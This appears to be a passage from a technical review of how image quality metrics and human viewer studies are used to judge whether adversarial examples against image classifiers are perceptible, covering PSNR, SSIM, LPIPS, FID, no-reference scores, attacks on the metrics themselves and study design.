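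Here $\hat{\phi}^{\,l}_{hw}$ is the scaled response of layer $l$ at position $(h,w)$, and the layer has $H_l$ by $W_l$ positions. The LPIPS weights $w_l$ were fitted to people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. Identical images score 0, and lower scores are better. The score has no natural maximum, although most published values are below 1.

DISTS (deep image structure and texture similarity) also uses network features but is more forgiving about texture. For each feature map, it compares the average response over the whole image, and then the pattern of responses, with formulas like those in SSIM:

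$$\mathrm{DISTS}(x,x') = 1 - \sum_{l,j}\left(\alpha_{lj}\,\frac{2\mu\mu' + c_1}{\mu^2+\mu'^2+c_1} + \beta_{lj}\,\frac{2\sigma_{\times}+c_2}{\sigma^2+\sigma'^2+c_2}\right)$$

The index $j$ runs over the feature maps of layer $l$. For each map, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance for the source image, the primed versions are those for the altered image, and $\sigma_\times$ is the covariance between the two images' maps. The learned weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ add up to 1. Identical images score 0, and lower is better. Because the means cover the whole map, replacing one patch of grass with another raises the DISTS score only slightly, even though every blade is in a different place.

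Both scores depend on networks that are vulnerable to attack. Dai and colleagues point out that optimisation can fool quality scores, including LPIPS. If an attack minimises LPIPS while searching for a wrong label, a low LPIPS shows that the minimisation worked, but it is weak evidence that the altered image looks like the original.

LPIPS and PSNR can disagree badly on real attacks. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) scored eight attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The paper's own attack, LTA, adjusts a photograph's code between the encoder and decoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion. ANDA, P2FA and GI-FGSM change pixels directly. The table gives scores for five attacks that used the same substitute classifier, and for photographs that were encoded and decoded without an attack.

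| Images | PSNR (higher is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANDA | 27.02 dB | 0.759 | 0.285 |
| P2FA | 26.92 dB | 0.765 | 0.232 |
| GI-FGSM | 25.86 dB | 0.718 | 0.323 |
| DiffAttack | 23.31 dB | 0.757 | 0.124 |
| LTA | 22.26 dB | 0.742 | 0.235 |
| Encoded and decoded, no attack | 25.98 dB | 0.843 | 0.118 |

ANDA has the highest PSNR of all eight attacks, at 27.0 dB, and DiffAttack has the second lowest, at 23.3 dB. In an 8-bit image, these values correspond to typical pixel changes of 11 and 17 steps out of 255. DiffAttack therefore changes pixel values considerably more, but its LPIPS is less than half of ANDA's. Their SSIM scores are almost equal.

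Shaar and colleagues describe the perturbations of pixel attacks as diffuse and texture-like. Classifier networks respond strongly to texture, so this noise should produce large feature differences from modest pixel changes. The other kind of attack shifts shades smoothly, which changes many pixels without creating new texture, so its feature differences should be small relative to its pixel changes.

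The photographs that went through the encoder without an attack support this explanation. Their PSNR is lower, and therefore worse, than that of ANDA's adversarial examples, but their LPIPS is far better. Which score to trust more depends on how well each agrees with viewers' judgments. In a small test by Shaar and colleagues, people took DiffAttack's images for originals far more often than those of P2FA and GI-FGSM.

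The last row is also a useful baseline, because any attack that works through an encoder loses some detail even without an adversarial change. DiffAttack's LPIPS of 0.124 is barely above the 0.118 for encoding and decoding alone. The comparison is rough, since DiffAttack has its own settings, but it suggests that much of the damage measured for DiffAttack may come from reconstruction. Papers on such attacks should report the scores of unattacked reconstructions alongside those of the adversarial examples.

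### Scores that need no source image

NIQE (natural image quality evaluator) and BRISQUE (blind/referenceless image spatial quality evaluator) look only at the altered image. Both start from a regularity in undistorted photographs. Take the brightness $I$ of each pixel, subtract the local mean $\mu$ and divide by the local standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\hat{I}(i,j) = \frac{I(i,j) - \mu(i,j)}{\sigma(i,j) + C}$$

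where $C$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In natural photographs, the resulting values follow a bell-shaped distribution of a fairly predictable form. Blur, noise and compression each distort that form in a typical way.

NIQE summarises the distribution with a set of features and measures how far they lie from those of a collection of good photographs:

$$\mathrm{NIQE} = \sqrt{(\nu_1-\nu_2)^{\top}\left(\frac{\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2}{2}\right)^{-1}(\nu_1-\nu_2)}$$

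where $\nu_1$ and $\Sigma_1$ are the mean and covariance of the features in the collection, and $\nu_2$ and $\Sigma_2$ are those in the image. BRISQUE has no comparable closed formula. It feeds similar features into a regression model that its designers trained on human ratings of distorted pictures, and usually returns a number between 0 and 100. Lower is better on both.

A low score means only that an image's fine-scale statistics resemble those of a good photograph, not that the image is genuine. Chen and colleagues measured a NIQE of 5.64 and a BRISQUE of 17.58 on unaltered photographs, and several of their attacks scored lower, down to 4.90 and 14.90. A diffusion model may have smoothed away some of the grain and compression artefacts that these scores penalise, which would lower the scores without making the photographs more natural. Neither score measures whether an image's content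 is plausible, so a dog with five legs can score well if its fur has plausible statistics.

NIQE can also rank attacks differently from the full-reference scores. Dai and colleagues compared PGD, which repeats the fast gradient sign step several times within a budget, with OPS, an attack built for transfer. Both had an $L_\infty$ budget of 16/255. OPS had a better NIQE than PGD (6.75 against 8.29) but a worse LPIPS (0.293 against 0.155).

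### Fréchet distance between sets of images

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a whole set of altered images with a reference set. A program runs every image through Inception, a classifier network, and keeps 2,048 numbers from a late layer. It then summarises each set by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these numbers and computes

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_a\|_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_a - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_a)^{1/2}\right)$$

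with $r$ for the reference set and $a$ for the altered one. Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Two sets with the same mean and covariance score 0, lower is better, and there is no maximum. The formula never pairs an altered image with its own source, so a few badly damaged pictures can disappear among a thousand good ones.

FID depends heavily on the number of images in each set. The covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and attack papers often estimate it from 1,000 images. Sampling error also inflates the first term of the formula. For two separate samples of $N$ photographs from the same collection, the expected value of $\|\mu_r-\mu_a\|_2^2$ is $2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)/N$ rather than zero. FID therefore tends to overstate the distance between small sets.

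Chen and colleagues report that unaltered photographs from their own test set had an FID of 57.8 against the reference statistics they used. Their main attack scored 59.6, and APA-GC, a rival that also uses a diffusion model, scored 72.0. APA-GC's score is about 20% worse than the main attack's, but it adds 14.2 points to the score of the unaltered photographs, while the main attack adds only 1.8. One of their weaker attacks scored 57.6, slightly better than the unaltered photographs, which reflects the limits of the score more than the quality of the attack.

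FIDs from different papers are not comparable unless the reference sets and sample sizes match. For example, Shaar and colleagues give DiffAttack an FID of 49.0, which is lower than the FID of the real photographs in Chen and colleagues' test set. If the two scores were comparable, DiffAttack's adversarial examples would be closer to real photographs than that test set is.

FID is also harder to interpret for adversarial examples because it uses a classifier's features, which attacks are designed to change. In Dai and colleagues' comparison of seven attacks at one budget, FID rises in the same order as success rate, from 41 for PGD, which succeeded 32% of the time, to 143 for OPS, which succeeded 96% of the time. PSNR shows no such pattern. Inception was also one of the classifiers the attacks had to fool. A high FID may therefore partly reflect an attack's success, in addition to any visible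 damage.

FID also ranks attacks differently from LPIPS. Among the eight attacks that Shaar and colleagues scored with the same substitute classifier, P2FA has the second-best LPIPS and the worst FID, while GI-FGSM has the worst LPIPS and the second-best FID.

### When the attack makes a new picture

Every full-reference score relies on the altered image being a version of its source. NatADiff, one of the attacks that Chen and colleagues tested, doesn't produce such a version. It gives a diffusion model the name of the class and has it generate a new picture from noise, steering it towards one that the classifier will get wrong. If the test photograph shows a polar bear, the result might show a different polar bear in a different place.

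Chen and colleagues still computed the full-reference scores, pairing each NatADiff image with a test photograph of the same class. The average PSNR was 9.06 dB, SSIM was 0.179 and LPIPS was 0.738, by far the worst results in their comparison. The PSNR means little, because two unrelated photographs would score about the same. If they have the same average brightness and the pixel values in each have a standard deviation of 0.25, the expected squared difference between them is $2 \times 0.25^2 = 0.125$, which gives a PSNR of 9.0 dB.

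NatADiff did better on the scores that don't pair images. Its BRISQUE was 18.06, close to the 17.58 of unaltered photographs, and its FID of 66.1 was close to DiffAttack's 65.4. Its NIQE was less favourable, at 6.74 against 5.64. Chen and colleagues flag the problem in a note to their table, but NatADiff would look very poor in another paper that copied only its PSNR. An attack of this kind is better judged by whether the picture passes as a photograph and whether people see the intended class in it.

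Some attacks fall in between. ACA starts from a real photograph, but Chen and colleagues note that it inserted an extra aircraft into one scene and redrew the surroundings of a van in another. Its PSNR was 17.96 dB and its LPIPS was 0.386. These scores are meaningful because ACA has a source image to compare against. They measure the loss of fidelity to that image, which counts against the attack only if the visual standard requires fidelity.

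### Settings that change the numbers

Even a score that suits the attack depends on details that papers sometimes leave out, such as the range of the pixel values, which is easy to get wrong. If a program stores values from −1 to 1, every difference is twice as large as on a scale from 0 to 1, so MAX should be 2. Computing PSNR with MAX set to 1 instead lowers the score by 6 dB, from 30.1 to 24.0 in the worked example. Perturbation budgets also depend on the range. One 8-bit step is 0.0039 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it was 0.007 in Goodfellow and colleagues' GoogLeNet demonstration, where the inputs covered a wider range.

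Different scores require pixel values in different ranges. Dai and colleagues used values from 0 to 1 for PSNR and multi-scale SSIM, from −1 to 1 for LPIPS, and whole numbers from 0 to 255 for FID. The constants in SSIM must also be scaled to the range. Guo and colleagues used 0.01 and 0.03 without squaring them. On values from 0 to 1, that would raise the contrast-structure score of the noisy wall from 0.75 to 0.97 and hide most of the damage.

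Resizing can change which of two images scores better. Halving the width and height of the example photograph by averaging blocks of four pixels partly cancels the random noise, so the noisy copy's PSNR rises from 30.1 to about 36.1 dB. The uniformly brightened copy stays at 30.1 dB. Attacks based on image generators often need a resize because the generator and the classifier work at different sizes. LTA decodes its images at 256 by 256 pixels, while many classifiers take 224 by 224. Dai and colleagues computed their scores at 224 by 224, as did Chen and colleagues.

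Attacks compute fractional pixel values, but ordinary image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255, so saving an altered image rounds it. On the example photograph, rounding alone typically moves the image by an $L_2$ distance of about 0.44, at a PSNR near 59 dB. This change is invisible, but it can undo an attack that only just succeeds. Chen and colleagues found this with Latent-HSJA, an attack that starts from a picture of another class and moves towards the source image along the boundary where the classifier's answer changes. Many of the resulting images returned to the original class when saved as 8-bit files. With 360 queries per image, the classifier was right on 37.9% of them and the FID was 67.5. With 7,200 queries, the images were closer to their sources and the FID improved to 60.9, but the classifier was right on 45.2%. An evaluator should therefore save each image, reload it,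 and compute both the quality scores and the success rate from the reloaded file.

The problem is most severe at very small budgets. Liu and colleagues report a success rate of 96.73% on ImageNet photographs with an $L_\infty$ budget of a single 8-bit step. Within that budget, each value in a saved file can only stay the same or move one step up or down.

An LPIPS score also has to be reported with its underlying network, or backbone. The usual options are AlexNet, VGG and SqueezeNet, older classifiers with different layers and separately fitted weights. Their scores are on different scales, so an LPIPS of 0.12 with AlexNet doesn't indicate the same amount of change as 0.12 with VGG. Dai and colleagues used AlexNet.

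Such details may help explain why published SSIM scores for DiffAttack differ. Shaar and colleagues report scores between 0.740 and 0.757, depending on which of three substitute classifiers the attack used. Chen and colleagues report 0.664, averaged over nine. The choice of classifier probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The sample of photographs, the attack's settings, the image size and the SSIM program may also contribute. It is therefore safer to run every attack on the same photographs and score all the saved files with the same program than to copy a rival attack's score from an earlier paper.

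## How well quality scores match what people see

PSNR and LPIPS can rank the same attacks in opposite orders, so at least one of them must sometimes disagree with viewers. Several groups have tested quality scores by showing people images from restricted attacks and comparing their answers with the scores. In one study, no pixel distance matched what people noticed, while in another, $L_2$ ranked hundreds of attacked images in nearly the same order as human raters did. Both results can be right because the viewers had different tasks and saw different kinds of damage.

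### When a change becomes visible

A pixel budget is usually meant to keep a change invisible, which assumes that some distance separates visible changes from invisible ones. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 of them, each with more than 100 citations, used pixel norms in their attacks. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, and the rest gave no reason.

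Sen and colleagues turned the assumption into a claim that an experiment can refute. The norms in question all have the form

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

where a larger $p$ gives more weight to the largest changes. $L_2$ has $p = 2$, and $L_\infty$ is the limit as $p$ grows. The claim is that for some fixed $p$, every source image has a threshold distance at which a typical viewer starts to notice a difference. The smallest change that a viewer detects is the just-noticeable difference. If the claim is true, all the just-noticeably different versions of one photograph lie at the same distance from it.

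In the experiment, 68 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, viewed photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat. Each press of an arrow key made the perturbation one step stronger. Participants stopped when the picture first looked different from the original, and they could step back to check. Ten perturbations on each of the three photographs made 30 trials. Four more trials contained a sudden, obvious change at a known step, and the analysis included only the 42 participants who reacted to all four changes at about the right moment.

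Eight of the ten perturbations change $s$ colour values by the same amount $a$, raising dark values and lowering bright ones. This gives every norm a simple form:

$$\|\delta\|_p = (s \cdot a^p)^{1/p} = a\,s^{1/p}$$

If two such perturbations change the same number of values, they are equally far from the source image only when $a$ is the same for both, whatever $p$ is. A person whose perception of differences matched a $p$-norm would therefore notice both at the same $a$.

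In the cat picture, both perturbations changed 288 red values, one scattering the changes over the picture and the other placing them around the eyes. The median participant noticed the scattered changes at 62 steps out of 255, but the changes around the eyes at 37. A difference this large would arise by chance about once in 100,000 experiments, so the result rules out the $L_p$ norm as a measure of visibility for every $p$ above zero. $L_0$ also fails, because it stays constant as the change grows stronger, yet people notice only the stronger versions.

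A norm also doesn't measure which changed values share a pixel, or whether a pixel belongs to an eye or to the background. In the panda image, participants noticed changes to 288 red values, each in a separate pixel, at a median of 57.5 steps. They noticed at 31 steps when the 288 changed values were all three colours in 96 pixels.

Sen and colleagues also looked for the least bad measure. They divided each just-noticeable distance by the size of the source image under the same measure. The 3-norm had the smallest spread across all participants and perturbations, so they chose it. The table shows why, using the medians for the panda converted into four norms, with colour values from 0 to 255.

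| Change to the panda | Values changed | Change per value when noticed | 1-norm | 2-norm | 3-norm | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three colours in 96 scattered pixels | 288 | 31 | 8,928 | 526 | 205 | 31 |
| Red in 288 scattered pixels | 288 | 57.5 | 16,560 | 976 | 380 | 57.5 |
| Central square of 101 by 101 pixels | 30,603 | 6 | 183,618 | 1,050 | 188 | 6 |
| Fast gradient sign noise | Nearly all | About 4 | 1,068,581 | About 2,070 | About 260 | About 4 |
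| Every value in the picture | 268,203 | 9.5 | 2,547,929 | 4,920 | 613 | 9.5 |
| Largest distance divided by smallest | | | 285 | 9.4 | 3.3 | 14 |

A perfect measure would give the same distance in every row. The 1-norm adds up faint changes across the whole picture until they far outweigh everything else, while $L_\infty$ does not depend on how many values have changed. The 3-norm is a better compromise, but its distances still differ by a factor of more than three.

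The table also shows roughly how large a budget can be before viewers notice the noise. The median participant noticed fast gradient sign noise on the panda once it changed each value by about 4 steps. Attack papers often allow several times as much, such as the 16 steps in the comparison by Dai and colleagues. The threshold probably varies with the photograph and the screen, but someone who can flip between the two images would probably notice noise four times as strong.

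SSIM did no better as a threshold. Among the just-noticeable versions of the panda image, those with fast gradient sign noise had clearly different SSIM scores from those in which every value had shifted. Earth mover's distance, which measures the work needed to turn one image's distribution of values into the other's, also failed.

Deep features gave an even larger mismatch. Sen and colleagues measured the distance between two images in the last hidden layer of Inception. For the macaw, the median just-noticeable distance was 1.8 with scattered red changes and 13.6 with a PGD attack. They had computed that attack against Inception, so it was bound to change Inception's features. This is a good reason not to judge an attack by the features of the network it targets. It is weaker evidence against LPIPS, which draws on several layers and has weights fitted to human judgements. They did not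 test LPIPS.

A test on three photographs can disprove a claim about all photographs, but it is too small to establish a safe perturbation budget. The procedure may also make people unusually sensitive to changes, because stepping through versions of a picture in the same place can make a faint change appear as a flicker. Someone who sees only the altered image would probably miss more.

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, had already found norms unreliable for a different purpose, judging whether an altered image keeps its label. Using handwritten digits and thumbnail photographs, they found that people may put two altered versions of an image into different categories even when both are at the same $L_0$, $L_2$ or $L_\infty$ distance from the original. Sen and colleagues object that little can be learned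 about ordinary photographs from such tiny images, because in ordinary photographs people notice a change long before they would call the picture something else. This objection limits what the thumbnails can show about visibility but doesn't weaken the finding about labels.

### Ranking images by visible damage

Larger distances might go with more visible damage even if no distance marks the limit of visibility. Fezza and colleagues tested this by attacking 12 ImageNet photographs with six methods at five strengths each, producing 360 adversarial examples. In a laboratory with controlled lighting, 18 observers saw each example beside its source image and rated the difference from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). An image's average rating is its mean opinion score.

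To compare a metric with these ratings, one can rank the images by each and compute Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between image $i$'s two ranks and $N$ is the number of images. Identical orders give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. For metrics where lower is better, only the size of the correlation matters. The second column below gives the ordinary linear correlation, which Fezza and colleagues computed after fitting an S-shaped curve from each metric to the ratings.

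| Metric | Rank correlation | Linear correlation after fitting |
|---|---|---|
| MAD | 0.973 | 0.977 |
| PSNR | 0.958 | 0.962 |
| $L_2$ | 0.958 | 0.914 |
| SSIM | 0.939 | 0.936 |
| $L_0$ | 0.915 | 0.885 |
| $L_\infty$ | 0.645 | 0.517 |

Most apparent distortion (MAD) did best of the 15 quality metrics in the study by Fezza and colleagues. It uses one calculation for faint distortions and another for obvious ones. The researchers conclude that the $L_p$ norms are unsuitable for measuring perceived perturbations and that the quality metrics are a solid alternative. They credit the metrics' success to features that model human vision.

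Their own results support this for $L_\infty$, but not for $L_2$. All 360 images were the same size, so PSNR, which contains no model of human vision, depends only on $L_2$. The two therefore rank the images in the same order and tie at 0.958. Of the 14 other metrics, only MAD ranks the images better than $L_2$, and the rest, including SSIM, rank them worse.

The linear correlation is 0.914 for $L_2$ and 0.962 for PSNR, but this gap only reflects how well the fitted curve suits each scale. $L_2$ works as well as PSNR for telling which of two images looks more damaged.

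### A larger test with a finer scale

All six attacks in that study follow the classifier's gradient, and most of them spread faint noise over the picture. *Stealthiness Assessment of Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, a different team from the one behind *AFLOW*) used a more varied collection. The team applied 12 attacks to 400 photographs, including some that change a few pixels drastically, some that alter square blocks and some that use generative networks. After removing the images that failed to fool Inception, they had 10,586 pairs of source and altered images. Sixty observers, divided into groups, rated the pairs, with 15 people rating each one.

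*Visual Quality Assessment of Adversarially Attacked Images* (Mezher, Deng and Karam, 2022) used the usual five-grade scale. Liu and colleagues found this scale too coarse for stealthy attacks because it gives every invisible change the same grade. In their replacement, an observer first looks at the two images for five seconds. If the difference is visible, the observer scores it from 0 to just under 80 according to how annoying it is.

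If the observer sees no difference, the software shows a greyscale picture of the perturbation alone, amplified 5 times. The observer raises the amplification until something appears. A perturbation that appears at 5 times scores 80, one that appears only at 20 times scores 95, and one that never appears scores 100. Dividing the scores by 100 gives a scale from 0 to 1.

The top fifth of this scale measures how strong the perturbation looks when amplified, not what a viewer sees in the altered image. The amplified picture leaves out the source image, so noise hidden in grass can look as strong as noise on a plain wall. This helps someone refining an attack see how much perturbation remains, but it also brings the ratings closer to a plain pixel difference and may favour metrics such as PSNR.

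The rule for discarding outliers also looks too strict. As printed, it removes any rating outside the 95% confidence interval of the average, which describes the uncertainty of the average rather than the spread of individual ratings. With 15 observers, that interval extends only half a standard deviation to either side, so the rule discards about 60% of the ratings if they follow a bell curve. The averages probably change little because the rule trims both ends, but it removes much of the genuine disagreement between observers.

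PSNR did best overall among the traditional metrics, with a rank correlation of only 0.885, and $L_2$ again tied with it. MAD, which had led in the smaller study, fell to 0.868. SSIM reached 0.827 and $L_\infty$ 0.657.

### Why PSNR succeeds on one collection and fails on another

A wide range of damage makes any metric look better. Suppose that a score equals the mean opinion plus an independent error. If the opinions have a standard deviation of $\sigma_q$ and the errors one of $\sigma_e$, the correlation between score and opinion is

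$$r = \frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

In the study by Fezza and colleagues, PSNR fitted to viewers' grades had a typical error of 0.36 grades. If the images were spread evenly from grade 1 to grade 5, an error of that size would give a correlation of 0.96, close to the published value. The correlation would be only 0.63 if the images were spread evenly within a single grade.

Fezza and colleagues chose attack settings to cover the whole quality scale, so their test included many easy comparisons between nearly perfect pictures and ruined ones. Their strongest fast gradient sign images had an $\epsilon$ of 0.4, while the strongest in the larger collection had 0.08, though the two teams may have used different pixel ranges. Attacks said to be invisible span a much narrower range of quality, and for these the correlation of 0.958 overstates how well the scores match what people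 see.

A small experiment with closely matched images fits this explanation. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019) showed 20 people a source image with up to 20 altered versions, all from the same late stage of one attack. They asked each person to pick the five versions closest to the source. The participants largely agreed with one another, but ranking the images by the 1-norm gave a different order.

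How well $L_2$ matches what people see also depends on the mix of attacks. When all the attacks add similar noise, a larger $L_2$ mostly means stronger, more visible noise. When the collection also contains other kinds of attack, an image with a larger $L_2$ can look better. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a fast gradient sign image had a PSNR of 28.4 dB and a mean opinion score of 0.33. An image from an attack that shifts pixels slightly had a worse PSNR, 27.4 dB, but a better opinion score, 0.58. Moving an edge by a fraction of a pixel changes many pixel values without adding visible grain.

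The effect is clearest for $L_0$, whose rank correlation was 0.915 on the gradient attacks and 0.182 on the mixed collection. Among gradient attacks, a stronger perturbation also tends to change more pixels. But an attack that drastically changes only a few pixels has a very small $L_0$ and can still leave bright specks that are easy to see.

Alongside their own rank correlations, Liu and colleagues report those for four older collections of distorted images, made to test quality metrics in general. LIVE, CSIQ and TID2013 contain conventional damage such as blur and compression. PIPAL adds the output of programs that restore or enlarge photographs.

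| Collection | Kinds of distortion | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fezza and colleagues | 6 attacks | 0.958 | 0.939 |
| Liu and colleagues | 12 attacks | 0.885 | 0.827 |
| LIVE | 5 | 0.873 | 0.948 |
| CSIQ | 6 | 0.810 | 0.865 |
| TID2013 | 24 | 0.687 | 0.727 |
| PIPAL | 40 | 0.255 | 0.340 |

SSIM beats PSNR on all four conventional collections but loses on both adversarial ones. PSNR probably does better there because restricted attacks contain a lot of plain noise, and the size of the pixel changes predicts how visible noise is. That size is less informative when the same pixel error may come from a blurred edge in one picture and an overall shift in brightness in another. PSNR's failure on PIPAL suggests it may also be unreliable for scoring attacks based on image generators, since their smooth, redrawn textures resemble restored photographs more than noise.

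### Scorers trained on attacked images

Liu and colleagues also trained their own scorer, A2SM, on their ratings. It uses two existing networks to extract features from the source and altered images, then takes the difference. It gives more weight to regions where the perturbation is strong or that are important in the source image, so a change around a cat's eyes could count for more. On test images, A2SM reached a rank correlation of 0.978.

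Weighting the regions adds little to this figure, since a version without those modules reached 0.970. The training data matter far more. With its original weights, AHIQ, an earlier scorer with a similar design, had a rank correlation of 0.457, which is worse than $L_\infty$. After retraining on the attacked images, it reached 0.972.

The test shows how well these scorers handle new photographs, but not new attacks. Liu and colleagues split their collection by source image, with 60% for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing, so all 12 attacks appeared in training. Every image also came from an attack on the same classifier, Inception. Liu and colleagues observe that the attack method shapes the pattern of a perturbation much more than the target classifier does, so the most informative check would be to leave one attack out of training and test on it, but they don't report doing this.

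The nearest substitute for a test on a new attack is to train A2SM on another collection and test it on their adversarial examples. When they trained it on TID2013, it reached 0.875, slightly below PSNR's 0.885. When they trained it on LIVE, CSIQ or PIPAL, it reached between 0.767 and 0.825. A new attack might resemble the 12 known ones more than TID2013 does, so 0.875 may underestimate A2SM's accuracy on it. Still, researchers who introduce a new kind of perturbation can't assume that A2SM will be as accurate as 0.978 suggests.

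*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) provides the main evidence on how well LPIPS matches what people see in adversarial images. It compared LPIPS distances with how easily people perceived the changes made by seven attacks, each at three strengths, and found a correlation of 0.94 when LPIPS used AlexNet as its backbone. Two of the attacks were the paper's own and limit the LPIPS distance directly. The 0.94 figure comes from a different task and is not a rank correlation, so it can't be used to judge whether LPIPS is better or worse than PSNR on the larger collection.

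### When the attack targets the metric

A metric that correlates well with human judgements on existing images may still be unreliable when an attacker optimises against it. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested this with sets of three small images, a reference and two distorted versions. They kept 12,227 sets in which all the human raters had chosen the same version as closer to the reference. They then perturbed that version slightly until the metric preferred the other one.

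The table shows the share of sets on which each metric agreed with people before any attack, and the share of those agreements that two attacks overturned. PGD could change each pixel value by at most about 4 steps out of 255. The one-pixel attack could change a single pixel by any amount.

| Metric | Agreement with people | Overturned by PGD | Overturned by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_2$ | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
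| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 89.8% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |

LPIPS with AlexNet agrees with people most often, but both attacks overturn most of its judgements. DISTS is almost as accurate and resists PGD better than $L_2$ does, although changing one pixel is enough to overturn two thirds of its judgements. Ghildyal and Liu checked by eye that the changes were imperceptible but did not test this with viewers. Their conclusion seems safe for PGD, where the average PSNR for LPIPS with AlexNet was 46.8 dB, but less certain for a drastically altered pixel in a 64 by 64 image.

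These attacks make a metric overestimate the difference between images. Someone who wants a visibly damaged adversarial example to score well needs the opposite error. Liu and colleagues tested A2SM for that error. They took fast gradient sign images of five strengths and added a second perturbation, with an $\epsilon$ of 0.005, designed to raise the score. The average score rose by between 0.09 and 0.20, depending on the strength of the original attack. Each grade of visible damage covers 0.20 on their scale, so the largest average rise was a full grade. They advise using A2SM only to judge finished images and never to guide an attack.

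Metrics that need no source image can also be attacked. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) attacked four of them in *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop*, using full-reference metrics to keep the changes hard to see.

Using a different metric for the final evaluation helps only partly. Ghildyal and Liu made 2,726 images that fool LPIPS with AlexNet by shifting pixels slightly, then added 20 steps of PGD. Without further adjustment, these images overturned 43% of the correct judgements by LPIPS with VGG, 33% by DISTS, 26% by SSIM and 12% by $L_2$. LPIPS with one backbone is therefore not an independent check on an attack that minimises LPIPS with another. A metric with a very different design is a better check, and a sample of human ratings is better still.

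Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, tried to repair the metric instead. They retrained its weights on deliberately perturbed images, so that it would learn to give the human answer despite the perturbation:

$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\ \mathrm{loss}\big(g_\theta(d_w(x, x_0+\delta),\, d_w(x, x_1)),\, h\big)$$

Here $d_w$ is the LPIPS distance with weights $w$, and $h$ records which of the distorted images $x_0$ and $x_1$ people found closer to the reference $x$. A small network $g_\theta$ predicts $h$ from the two distances. The inner step searches for the most damaging perturbation $\delta$, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce its effect. The AlexNet features stay fixed, which may limit how much the training helps.

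R-LPIPS made modest gains over LPIPS under attack. When PGD changed one of the two images by up to 8/255, agreement with people on images distorted by neural networks was 75.2% for R-LPIPS and 70.0% for LPIPS. On conventional distortions, agreement was 66.3% for R-LPIPS and 64.2% for LPIPS, and on colourised images R-LPIPS did slightly worse than LPIPS. Without any attack, R-LPIPS scored 3.6 points lower than LPIPS on conventional distortions and about the same elsewhere.

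Ghazanfari and colleagues also searched for changes of at most 0.05 per value that made LPIPS as large as possible. For nearly all the photographs, the LPIPS score rose above 0.5, a level at which people should see a difference. R-LPIPS stayed far below 0.5 even when the search targeted it directly. But that threshold comes from experiments with ordinary LPIPS, and retraining the weights to produce R-LPIPS can change the scale. The comparison would be more convincing if it included R-LPIPS scores for images that people can easily tell apart.

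The same doubt applies when R-LPIPS is used to limit an attack. One attack reduced a specially defended classifier's accuracy to 9.8% with an LPIPS limit of 0.5, and to 0.2% with an R-LPIPS limit of 0.5. Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that R-LPIPS produces stronger attacks, but a limit of 0.5 may allow larger changes to the image on the R-LPIPS scale than on the LPIPS scale. They judged from example images that the perturbations were invisible, and did not ask viewers to compare the two sets.

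## Testing with human viewers whether altered images pass as real

Most of the human ratings used in those comparisons came from people who saw each altered image beside its source. This tests fidelity to the source, which suits restricted attacks. Unrestricted attacks need a test of realism, so researchers show viewers one image at a time and ask whether someone has modified it.

Fazlija and colleagues built *SCOOTER* around the single-image task and published the software so that others can repeat the procedure on new attacks. They tested six unrestricted attacks, with 346 participants in total.

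### How SCOOTER runs the task

Participants come from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research, and work on their own computers. They first take a colour-vision test of five dotted pictures, one of which contains no digit. One wrong answer ends their participation. Many people failed to choose "I don't see a digit" for the picture without one, so Fazlija and colleagues suspect that some of them were inattentive rather than colour-blind.

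The participants then read what counts as a modification, such as filters, recolouring, noise or unnaturally sharp edges. They also read a warning that the photographs date from the early 2000s and that indoor lighting can give a genuine picture a yellow cast. As a comprehension check, they pick the modified image in each of six pairs. They need at least five correct answers, which random guessing would produce about 11% of the time.

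Fazlija and colleagues made the modified images for this check by hand in an online photo editor, so the check doesn't teach viewers to recognise a particular attack. In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026), participants practise on two clean images and two attacked ones with obvious noise, although the study tests whether a change in lighting is acceptable. Viewers who have just learned to look for noise may overlook a change in lighting. However, that study seats everyone in the same room at the same 27-inch monitor, whereas *SCOOTER* has no control over participants' screens.

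In the main part of *SCOOTER*, each participant rates 106 images in random order. Fifty are unaltered photographs, 50 come from one attack, and six are attention checks. The software draws the two sets of 50 independently, so a participant usually doesn't see both versions of the same photograph. Ratings run from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), with 0 for unsure.

Three of the six attention checks are badly corrupted pictures that any attentive person would call modified. The other three are photographs with a written instruction to choose a particular answer. Fazlija and colleagues exclude anyone who fails two or more checks. For their first experiment, they invited 128 people and kept 74. Seventeen had failed the colour test, 16 the comprehension check and five the attention checks, and the rest had left early or had technical problems.

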